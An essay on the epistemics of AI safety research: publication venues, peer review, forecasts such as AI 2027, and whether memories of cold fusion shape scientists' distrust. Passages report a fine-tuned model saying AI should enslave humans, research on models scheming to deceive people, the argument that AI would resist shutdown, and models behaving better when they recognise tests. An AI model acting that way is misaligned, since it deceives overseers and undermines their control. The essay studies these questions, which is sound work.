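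LessWrong has a more selective offshoot for technical work, the AI Alignment Forum. According to *AI Alignment Forum*, an encyclopaedia entry on another forum, it officially launched on 29 October 2018. Its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a journal or a conference, but that a website could review work faster and more thoroughly. Unlike a journal's referees, who vet manuscripts, the forum's members vet authors. Researchers must win the trust of existing members to join, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment research is not enough.

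AI safety researchers also post preprints on arXiv before peer review, as nearly everyone in machine learning does. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, told the publication Transformer that by the time a big paper reaches a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter.

AI companies publish reports on their own models, and their staff decide what to publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff closely checking papers, mostly for things that would look bad. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If these accounts are right, company research is more likely to understate the danger than to exaggerate it.

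Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, treat the people who use these routes as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They describe recruitment and research as reinforcing each other, and imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Much of the community's funding comes from donors who share its concerns, many of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

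How people came to hold a belief does not show whether it is true, but it affects how much their agreement counts as evidence. Agreement among ten researchers who learned the same arguments on the same website is weaker evidence than agreement among ten who reached the same view separately. The same is true of critics. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the introduction to a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. If that is true, peer-reviewed venues have also favoured some opinions over others.

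### Yudkowsky's case for reasoning ahead of science

Many prominent safety researchers say that Yudkowsky's writings drew them into the field, and several of those essays argue that people may reasonably believe a claim before science accepts it. In *Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence* (2007), he argues that if a police commissioner privately tells you a man is a gangster, you have good reason not to insult him, even if a court would not admit the commissioner's word as evidence. Courts and science both accept only some kinds of evidence because each serves a social purpose. Readers can reasonably believe Yudkowsky when he says he is wearing white socks as he writes, but the statement is not scientific because they cannot verify it by experiment.

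This much is hard to dispute. He went further in May 2008, in *The Dilemma*, which uses an example from quantum physics. A particle can be in several states at once, yet a measurement finds only one of them. One account says that the other states disappear, or "collapse". In the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome happens, each in its own branch of reality. Yudkowsky argues as follows:

1. Many-worlds is simpler, because it needs no extra rule for collapse. One could write both theories as computer programs and count the lines.
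2. Both theories fit all the evidence so far.
3. Probability theory favours the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well.
4. Scientific tradition asks a new theory to win by making a new prediction that comes true, and many-worlds offers none.

He therefore concludes that physicists who reject many-worlds are following the rules of science, and that they reach the wrong answer by doing so. He wants readers to choose between the two.

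Yudkowsky knew that science lets experiments decide because people who trust their own armchair reasoning tend to drift into fantasy. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough* he calls Bayesian reasoning stricter than science but also much harder to use. A reader quoted in *Seq Rerun Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* asks what happens if you are bad at estimating priors or can't think of all the alternatives. The same reader complains that nobody believes Yudkowsky's version of collapse.

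The quantum physics example also suits Yudkowsky's case about as well as any could, because nobody disputes the evidence and simplicity has a fairly exact meaning. He says that in healthcare or economics it may be impossible to work out formally which hypothesis is simplest. Predictions about advanced AI depend on companies, governments and machines that don't exist yet, so they look much more like economics than quantum physics. His better argument about AI is the practical one that some experiments could kill everyone, so nobody can wait for their results. That is a good reason to act on an uncertain argument, but not to be confident in it.

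### Three kinds of claim

Warnings about AI contain measurements of how existing models behave, conceptual arguments about what more capable systems would do, and forecasts of what will happen and when. Each needs to be checked differently. The table applies the four demands of the publication norm to a recent example of each.

| Example | Experts before press | Evidence open to checking | Refereed | What others can do |
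|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, 2025 (measurement) | same time | mostly | within the year | repeat it |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 (argument) | partly, on forums | yes | no | criticise it |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 (forecast) | partly, in draft | yes | no | criticise it and wait |

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues posted a preprint on an effect they called emergent misalignment. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Then they asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The team also trained another copy of GPT-4o on the same flawed code but changed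 the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class. That copy behaved normally, so the flawed code alone could not have caused the change.

Betley's team also released its data, and within months other groups had reproduced the effect in other models, some small enough to run on an ordinary computer. A machine learning conference accepted the paper in 2025, and *Nature* published a version in January 2026, eleven months after the preprint. By then, the replications had provided stronger evidence for the result than peer review could. The work's weak point is its use of a closed model, because the company can withdraw the model at any time, and nobody could then repeat the original experiment exactly.

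Researchers can replicate a model's behavior and still disagree about how to interpret it. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, also writing in a preprint, compared research on "scheming", in which models appear to deceive people in pursuit of hidden aims, with attempts about fifty years ago to teach language to apes. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and read too much into striking anecdotes. In a passage that the publication Transformer quotes, Summerfield's team says that a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the scheming papers, and that many of them already expected AI to be dangerous. The team takes the risk seriously and wants better experiments.

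Showing that a model can misbehave is much easier than showing that it won't. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that this difference separates safety research from the rest of AI, where a model that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time counts as excellent. For safety, the remaining 0.1 percent matters most. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After a thousand such tests, the rate could still be 0.3 percent, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests. These bounds apply to real use only if the tests resemble it and the model doesn't behave better because it recognises a test.

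**Conceptual arguments.** Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 as a trade book, without academic referees. Specialists had already argued over its main ideas online for years. Its premises and reasoning are all in print for anyone to criticize, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't withhold experimental details as Fleischmann and Pons did. But because the argument has no experiment to replicate, a critic can only show that a premise is false or that a conclusion does not follow, as Barnett and colleagues tried to do.

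A computer cannot check the argument as it would a proof, because words such as "goal" have no exact definition in it. Referees could have helped by asking for answers to the best existing objections, as philosophy journals regularly do, though they could not have certified that the conclusion is true. Researchers can also test parts of the argument by experiment, so that those parts no longer depend on who argues better. For example, experiments on current systems can partly answer whether training gives models aims that nobody intended.

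In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published a forecast, *AI 2027*, on a website. In its scenario, AI outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and surpasses people at almost everything by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. The authors showed drafts to many outside readers before publication and also published the calculations behind the dates.

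Those calculations soon drew a detailed attack from a physicist who blogs as titotal. Part of it concerned how fast AI progresses to longer tasks, with length measured by how long they take a person. In one version of the model, each doubling of that length took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then all the doublings there will ever be take

*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10*T*

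months. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, AI can do tasks of unlimited length after 45 months, whether it starts from tasks of an hour or of a second. The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model. No journal was involved, and the exchange took weeks.

This checking tested the model, but it couldn't show whether the predictions would come true. Anyone can run the forecasters' code and get the same dates, which confirms only the arithmetic. Testing the predictions themselves means waiting, and the outcome of a single one may not tell people much. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gives it 5 percent. If it happens, Bayes' rule shifts the odds towards the forecaster by a factor of 10. If it doesn't, the odds shift towards the sceptic by a factor of only 1.9, because the forecaster also gave it a 50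 percent chance of not happening. A forecaster who wants to be tested should therefore publish many dated predictions, including some about the near future.

### Why researchers work outside journals

Speed is the usual reason for publishing arguments about AI risk outside peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. A company may have replaced a model by the time referees approve a paper about it. Researchers who expect human-level AI within a few years also see little point in spending a year on revisions.

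Suitable referees are also scarce. In *An Alignment Journal Features and Policies*, the founders of a new journal complain that traditional journals seldom have expertise in the alignment literature, and that machine learning conferences overvalue short-term capability gains. A theoretical paper that improves no benchmark score is unlikely to be accepted at such a conference. The reviewers there are unpaid and rushed, and some leave the reviewing to a chatbot, a practice that ICML, one of the main conferences, has condemned. AI risk arguments published without this kind of review may therefore not lose much by it.

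On a forum, by contrast, anyone with a good objection can post it the same day, and the author can answer in public. Titotal's criticism of *AI 2027* shows how well this can work. But the journal's founders, who come from this community, say that only the most popular posts reliably get deep expert review. Outsiders also have no simple way to tell which posts have had it.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons safety researchers outside academia gave him for not publishing in the usual venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were busy and nobody wanted to write them. Only the last reason relates to speed, and none is a complaint about the quality of peer review.

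### What they lose

It is worrying when people discuss their arguments only with colleagues, because they are likely to get objections they have heard before. Extra readers help little if they all share an unquestioned assumption. Researchers in natural language processing, an older branch of AI that studies text and speech, complain that newcomers from the safety community "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods, which a referee from that branch would have noticed.

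Funding ties make it harder to criticise AI risk arguments candidly. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into work on the transition to advanced AI. Transformer also discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The field is small, and researchers, funders and company staff are often friends or former colleagues, so a reviewer who publishes a harsh review may lose a grant or a job.

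David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes critically about effective altruism, sees the lack of anonymous review as a serious weakness. In *Epistemics Part 1 Introduction*, he contrasts scholarly work, which independent experts vet anonymously, with the blog posts, podcasts and foundation reports that effective altruists often use to spread their ideas. His own piece is a blog post, and he admits in it that the blog is largely unvetted. He also objects that forum comments arrive after publication, that most commenters are not specialists, and that nobody can require the author to revise.

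He is right about the last point, as *AI 2027* illustrates. Its forecasters changed their model voluntarily, and another author could have ignored the criticism and kept the original dates. Journals have more power, but they use nearly all of it before publication. Once a paper has appeared, its author can often ignore critics too, as NASA did for a while over the arsenic bacterium.

There is little evidence on how well the field checks its work. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations properly, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met his standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He concludes that such checks cannot be common. But he classified all the papers himself, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such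 checks could be as high as 28 percent. The measure is also harsh on new papers, which nobody has had time to replicate. The emergent misalignment preprint would have failed it in February 2025, but by the end of the year its results were among the better replicated in the field.

### Moves towards review

In October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference had accepted them through peer review. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them easy to produce with language models, and that it described the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule. The change was not aimed at AI risk, but researchers with a conceptual argument about it must get the paper through peer review first or post it on a forum instead, while those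 who run an experiment can still post it on arXiv at once.

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 others posted one of the best-known papers on AI risk to arXiv. The short paper called for much more safety research and for government oversight of advanced AI. About a week later, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety. *Science* published a revised version of the paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024. Under arXiv's 2025 rule, the group would probably have had to wait for *Science* to accept the paper before posting it, and would have had to circulate it some other way before the summit.

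Some work that once stayed outside journals is now published in them. In September 2025 *Nature* published a refereed paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that had been public since January. In response to the referees, DeepSeek added details about the model's training data and safety, and toned down language that made it sound human. In *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), the journal's editors urged others to do the same. The review gave outsiders more information about the model, but the referees had no say over its release eight months earlier. Readers can also see more of the review process than they could in 1989, when *Nature* and the Utah chemists disagreed about whether the chemists had answered the referees. Nature (2025) announced that every research paper submitted from 16 June of that year would, if published, appear with its referees' reports and the authors' replies.

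Governments have sponsored another kind of check, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. It first appeared in January 2025, with a second edition in February 2026. About a hundred experts contribute, with an advisory panel nominated by some thirty countries and several international bodies. They assess existing research and make no policy recommendations, much as climate scientists do for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The first edition reported that some experts thought losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. No one can replicate such judgements, but the method suits a question on which experts are divided because it shows readers how far they disagree, which a single paper or forum post rarely does.

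Alignment researchers are also starting a journal. Its first announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, says that forums and preprint servers avoid the gaps in conventional review, but usually by sacrificing quality control and legitimacy. The founders intend to pay referees. Under one proposed scale, a referee would earn $100 plus $20 a page, and twice that for an excellent report. The referee would also earn $100 for each week saved on a four-week deadline and $300 for writing a public summary. An excellent report on a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500. The summary would describe the paper's strengths and weaknesses and appear beside the authors' abstract.

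By the autumn of 2026 the journal had begun inviting papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. According to *The Alignment Journal Organization Personnel and Scope*, the journal's editors include academics such as Andrew Saxe, a neuroscientist at University College London, and people who became known through the forums. Most of its money comes from funds that support AI safety, so it will not by itself bring new funders to this work.

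It will also cover only part of the case for AI risk. The editors want theorems, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", and they welcome refutations. They will reject measurements of how one model behaves unless these support a more general conclusion, and they are unlikely to consider papers on governance or the effects of AI on society. A forecast like *AI 2027* would have little chance of acceptance. Readers also won't learn why a paper was rejected, because only accepted papers get a public summary and the discussion of the others stays confidential.

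## Does the memory of cold fusion make scientists distrust AI risk arguments?

Scientists who remember cold fusion could plausibly distrust the case for catastrophic AI risk because so much of it first appeared on forums and blogs. However, a brief search found no scientist who gives cold fusion as a reason to doubt AI risk, and no study of whether the memory has any effect. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from interviews, surveys and sceptics' published arguments.

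### Four links in a chain

The memory of cold fusion can cause this distrust only if four things are true:

1. **Scientists remember the episode.** A survey could establish this by asking scientists of different ages and fields what happened in 1989.
2. **They learned from it not to trust unreviewed claims.** If so, people who know the story should judge unreviewed papers more harshly than similar people who do not.
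3. **They think this rule covers arguments about AI risk.** In interviews, they would object to forums, blogs and preprints without any prompting.
4. **The rule makes them believe the arguments less, or stop reading them.** Only an experiment could show this convincingly.

Such a chain can be weak even if every link is plausible. Suppose that 70 percent of scientists remember the episode well, half of those take the rule from it, 40 percent of those apply the rule to AI risk, and 30 percent of those change their opinion as a result. None of these invented figures is very low, but together they mean that cold fusion changes the opinion of only about 4 percent of scientists on AI risk.

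Scientists can also distrust unreviewed claims without thinking of cold fusion, because the norm against such claims is older. If a physicist refuses to read a forum post about AI, that is evidence that the physicist cares where claims are published, but not that cold fusion is the reason.

### The comparisons people do make

Price links cold fusion and AI risk most closely, and he does so to argue against dismissing either. In 2017 the Cambridge centre he had helped to found held a workshop on risk and the culture of science. The organisers called some of the speakers "mavericks" because these researchers felt that a poor reputation had affected their work. Their fields included AI risk, nanotechnology risk, geoengineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the climate) and cold fusion. So at least some people working on AI risk thought they faced the same kind of disapproval as cold fusion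 researchers. But the fields may have been unpopular for separate reasons, and nothing about the workshop suggests that one had damaged the reputation of another.

Christopher Summerfield's team used ape-language research, not cold fusion, to warn people who study scheming in AI. That warning applies equally to refereed papers.

Religion and films come up more often than cold fusion. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had viewed the field as they would someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Richards and colleagues compare worrying about extinction by AI with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks AI is extremely dangerous, collected insults from critics, including "crypto-religious",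 "alchemists", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "pseudoscientific", but did not count how often critics use each one. People often call cold fusion pseudoscientific, but they also say it of astrology. Some of the critics may have had cold fusion in mind, but nothing in these examples suggests it.

### Who remembers 1989, and what they learned

Messinger and colleagues write that most of their readers will know something of cold fusion's history and reputation. They are probably right, but they give no measurement, and they were writing for people interested in how scientists decide what counts as science.

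A scientist who was 25 at the time of the press conference is about 62 now, and scientists under 37 had not yet been born. AI researchers are especially young. Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them in 2022. Judging by when they finished their first degrees, half were about 30 or younger, so more than half had not been born in March 1989.

Younger scientists know the case only as a story that teachers and colleagues tell, which could make it less influential or more. People who followed the news at the time may remember weeks of uncertainty, but a teaching story usually has a moral, and this one often omits that referees had accepted the paper.

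If living memory of cold fusion causes distrust of AI risk arguments, physicists and chemists over about 60 should distrust those arguments more than their younger colleagues do. An age gap alone would be weak evidence, because older scientists have also seen several waves of excitement about AI end in disappointment. The gap would also have to be wider in physics and chemistry than in fields that cold fusion hardly affected, such as linguistics.

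Remembering cold fusion does not commit anyone to a rule about peer review. Goodstein called the episode a "classic case study" of how scientists convince themselves that they know something that is not so, which can happen whether or not a journal has reviewed their work. Messinger and colleagues point out that his words could also describe the critics' overconfidence. They and Price, who know the history of cold fusion far better than most scientists do, conclude from it that scientists should be slower to dismiss strange claims. Others may have learned to ask for open data and independent checks, which researchers say they value in preprints.

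### What AI researchers say when asked

The interviews analysed in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) are the most detailed source on how AI researchers respond to the arguments. Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Gates put two arguments to the interviewees. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The second was that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off, because they could not pursue their goals once switched off. The interviewees were divided on both.

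Those who disagreed mostly attacked the reasoning. They said developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that testing would catch dangerous faults, or that AI did not need to be perfectly aligned. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI, and eleven thought other global dangers were greater. Shermohammed and Gates do not list where the arguments were published among the common objections.

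This counts only slightly against the hypothesis, because Gates presented the arguments in conversation and the interviewees had no venue to object to. Still, five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said they had done something new at work because of it, although no referee had approved what Gates told them. But there was no comparison group, people may exaggerate to please an interviewer, and a lasting effect need not mean more worry.

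Only 41 percent of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, so the rest can hardly have rejected the alignment literature because of where it appeared. The interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, and many more researchers have probably heard of alignment since.

In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) tested how presentation affects researchers' reactions. They showed introductions to AI safety to 28 randomly chosen authors from machine learning conferences, who rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The participants preferred technical material written by and for machine learning researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on extinction, and in many of their comments they asked for empirical evidence or called the material "speculative".

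An academic style did not help by itself, since the material by Joseph Carlsmith, who argues as a philosopher, came last. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, came first, which would be surprising if these readers distrusted anything that had not been peer reviewed. But with only 28 people, each average rating is uncertain by nearly 0.4 standard deviations either way, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

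Gates and Burns did not show people the same text under different labels, so they could not separate the effect of the venue from that of the content. Commenters on the study noticed that Steinhardt barely discusses extinction, which makes his posts easier to agree with. One suggested putting the names of admired researchers on a less popular essay to see whether its ratings rose. Gates replied that status almost certainly mattered. If so, some apparent distrust of forums may be distrust of unfamiliar authors.

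### Unfamiliarity, and which way it works

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of the 1,090 people who were emailed the survey. Two thirds were academics. Field asked how well they understood ideas behind AI risk, including "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but that was the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.

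Even experts are often unfamiliar with specialised terms. In the same survey, 43 percent knew equally little about empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning.

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people do not usually read about a subject they think is silly, so scepticism may also cause unfamiliarity. The same pattern would appear if the memory of cold fusion put scientists off reading about AI risk, and the survey cannot distinguish this from simple ignorance. About ten participants were safety researchers, who knew the terms and worried more, and they may account for much of the correlation.

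There may also be less distrust to explain than the hypothesis assumes. In the survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought such risks were generally overstated. At least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible. Field also cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. People who already care about safety may be more likely to answer such surveys, but the results still suggest that the profession is willing to consider the subject.

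Field also ran a small experiment. Each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random:

- an account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher
- an older warning about several technologies by Bill Joy
- a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *WIRED* article on AI that did not mention extinction

No passage had a statistically significant effect on opinions. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage. A simple comparison of two groups that small has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is very large for a short reading. Field compared people's answers before and after reading, which is more sensitive, but the experiment could still easily have missed a modest effect. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. He is also the best-known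 AI researcher of the four writers, so again the writer's standing may have mattered as much as the argument.

### Physicists and chemists may differ

All three studies recruited mainly at machine learning conferences, so they are weak evidence on this question. AI researchers read preprints every day, and few have any professional connection with nuclear physics or electrochemistry. It was physicists and chemists who spent the spring of 1989 trying to make the Utah cell work, and their students are more likely to have heard about it. People in those fields may judge an unreviewed argument about AI differently.

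At least one physicist was willing to read such arguments. *Artificial intelligence, extrapolation, and physical constraints* (2024), a post by a physicist who blogs about nanoscale physics, discusses a series of essays on AI. It opens with an apology for the author's own lack of expertise in AI and invites readers to dismiss what follows. This is a single case, and a physicist who keeps a blog is probably more tolerant of informal publishing than most physicists are.

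### The reasons sceptics give in print

If scientists rejected AI risk arguments because the arguments lacked peer review, some would presumably say so. Yampolskiy lists 35 objections in six groups, and none concerns publication. The closest is that AI safety researchers do not write code, which is a complaint about expertise. Another, "anti-media bias", refers to researchers who associate every warning with Hollywood because of sensational news coverage.

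Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct three arguments that they consider the most popular in the media:

- **Distraction.** Talk of extinction takes attention away from the harm AI does now, and benefits technology companies.
- **Human frailty.** AI becomes dangerous through people's carelessness, poor judgement or malice, so society can deal with those faults and need not spend much on scenarios of AI taking over.
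- **Checkpoints.** Before AI could kill everyone, people would have several chances to stop it, for example by not building it or by not giving it weapons.

They find all three unconvincing. They answer the distraction argument by pointing out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk. They answer the checkpoints argument by saying that a superintelligent system could probably get round any barrier that came after its creation. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so their verdict on the sceptics is not neutral. The paper's list of the sceptics' arguments is still useful, and it closely matches the essay by Richards and colleagues, who make the distraction and checkpoints arguments themselves.

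| Reason for doubt | Yampolskiy's 35 objections | Swoboda and colleagues' 3 arguments | Richards and colleagues' essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is unlikely or manageable | most | 2 | yes |
| Other problems matter more | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Those who warn have commercial motives | none | part of 1 | no |
| Nobody has reviewed the arguments | none | none | no |

The table omits unfamiliarity with the literature because sceptics do not give it as a reason for their own views. Yampolskiy gives it as a reason for other people's views, and complains that many commentators seem not to know it at all. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose criticism is among the best known, object to how people arrive at their probability estimates, not to where they publish them.

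Barnett and colleagues come closest to complaining about publication. They say that their company's critics offer "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that represents the whole AI safety community. They object that the case is scattered and varies from one author to the next. A refereed review article might fix that, but so might a widely accepted book.

Sceptics of AI risk are badly placed to complain about venue, because they also mostly argue outside peer review. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that develops the sceptical position in detail. Grace's *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (2022) contains two talks, a podcast, a post on *Scientific American*'s blog network and an online debate. The list is incomplete and may have missed academic papers. But Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the *Scientific American* post, is one of the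 most prominent AI researchers and could surely have written for a journal if he had thought the question required it.

The best evidence that informal publishing has hurt the field comes from David Krueger, who told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". He had earlier warned readers of LessWrong that some established researchers placed them at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and are very sure of themselves. He attributed this to claims that the forum's users had endorsed without good support, such as that AI systems will be "rational agents". Referees might have struck out such claims, so the lack of review probably contributed to the field's bad reputation. But the researchers Krueger described had seen enough of the forum to dislike its content, and were not rejecting it simply because it was a forum.

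That reputation has since improved. Saphra calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to one training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years. Much of the work still appears on the same forums and preprint servers, so venue was probably not the main obstacle. The rapid progress of AI is a more likely reason for the change.

A scientist who dismisses a forum post without reading it has no reason to write a reply, so the people most affected by the rule would not appear in any of this evidence. The published objections are therefore better evidence of what readers of the arguments think than of why other scientists never read them.

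### An experiment that could test it

Researchers could give a large group of physicists and chemists the same short argument about AI risk. They would tell half the group that it came from a peer-reviewed journal and the other half that it came from a preprint. Before reading the argument, half of each group would read a paragraph about cold fusion, and the other half a paragraph of equal length about an uncontroversial discovery. Everyone would then rate how convincing the argument was and decide whether to open the full text. These responses would separately measure belief and willingness to read further.

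The 2023 paper by Bengio, Hinton and others would be good material, because it appeared first as a preprint and then in *Science*. The researchers could choose a passage that is the same in both versions and truthfully attribute it to either one. A forum post might provoke a stronger reaction than a preprint, but it would be harder to find one that a journal had also published.

If the hypothesis is right, the reminder of cold fusion should lower the ratings of the preprint more than those of the journal article. If it lowers both equally, it makes people more suspicious in general. If people rate the preprint lower by the same amount whether or not they read about cold fusion, then venue matters, but the reminder doesn't add to its effect.

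The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researchers need

people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

A study would need about 390 people in each group, or 780 in total, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale that Field used. That sample would be enough to test the effect of venue alone or of the reminder alone.

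Testing whether the reminder has a different effect on the preprint than on the journal article takes far more people, because researchers would be comparing two differences, each with its own random error. Detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between them would require about 780 people in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in total. At a response rate of 10 percent, like Field's, researchers would have to write to about 31,000 scientists. A smaller study, with 780 people in total, could show everyone the preprint and vary only the reminder, but researchers could not then distinguish distrust of unreviewed work from a general increase in suspicion.

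The study could find no effect even if cold fusion has influenced physicists for years, because a reminder changes nothing if they all already have it in mind. The researchers should therefore ask participants what they know about 1989, but only after they have given their ratings, since the question is itself a reminder. A positive result would show that people distrust arguments about AI more after somebody mentions cold fusion, but not that they ever think of it on their own.
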